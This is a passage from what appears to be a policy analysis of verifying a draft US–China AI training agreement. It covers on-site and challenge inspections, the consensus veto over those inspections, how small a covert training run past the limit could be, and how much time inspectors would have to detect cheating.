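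Inspectors inside the building would therefore matter more than satellites. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would already be at the declared clusters. The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours. But the agreement's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

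A small violation would also be harder to find than a mobilization. A thousand H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days while using about 0.7 megawatts. A government could install them in an ordinary building without using priority ratings.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough to leave time for the restart. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating after a year needs 8.61 months to catch up. Inspectors then have about six and a half months to find the violation if the leader needs two months to restart, and about seven weeks if it needs seven months.
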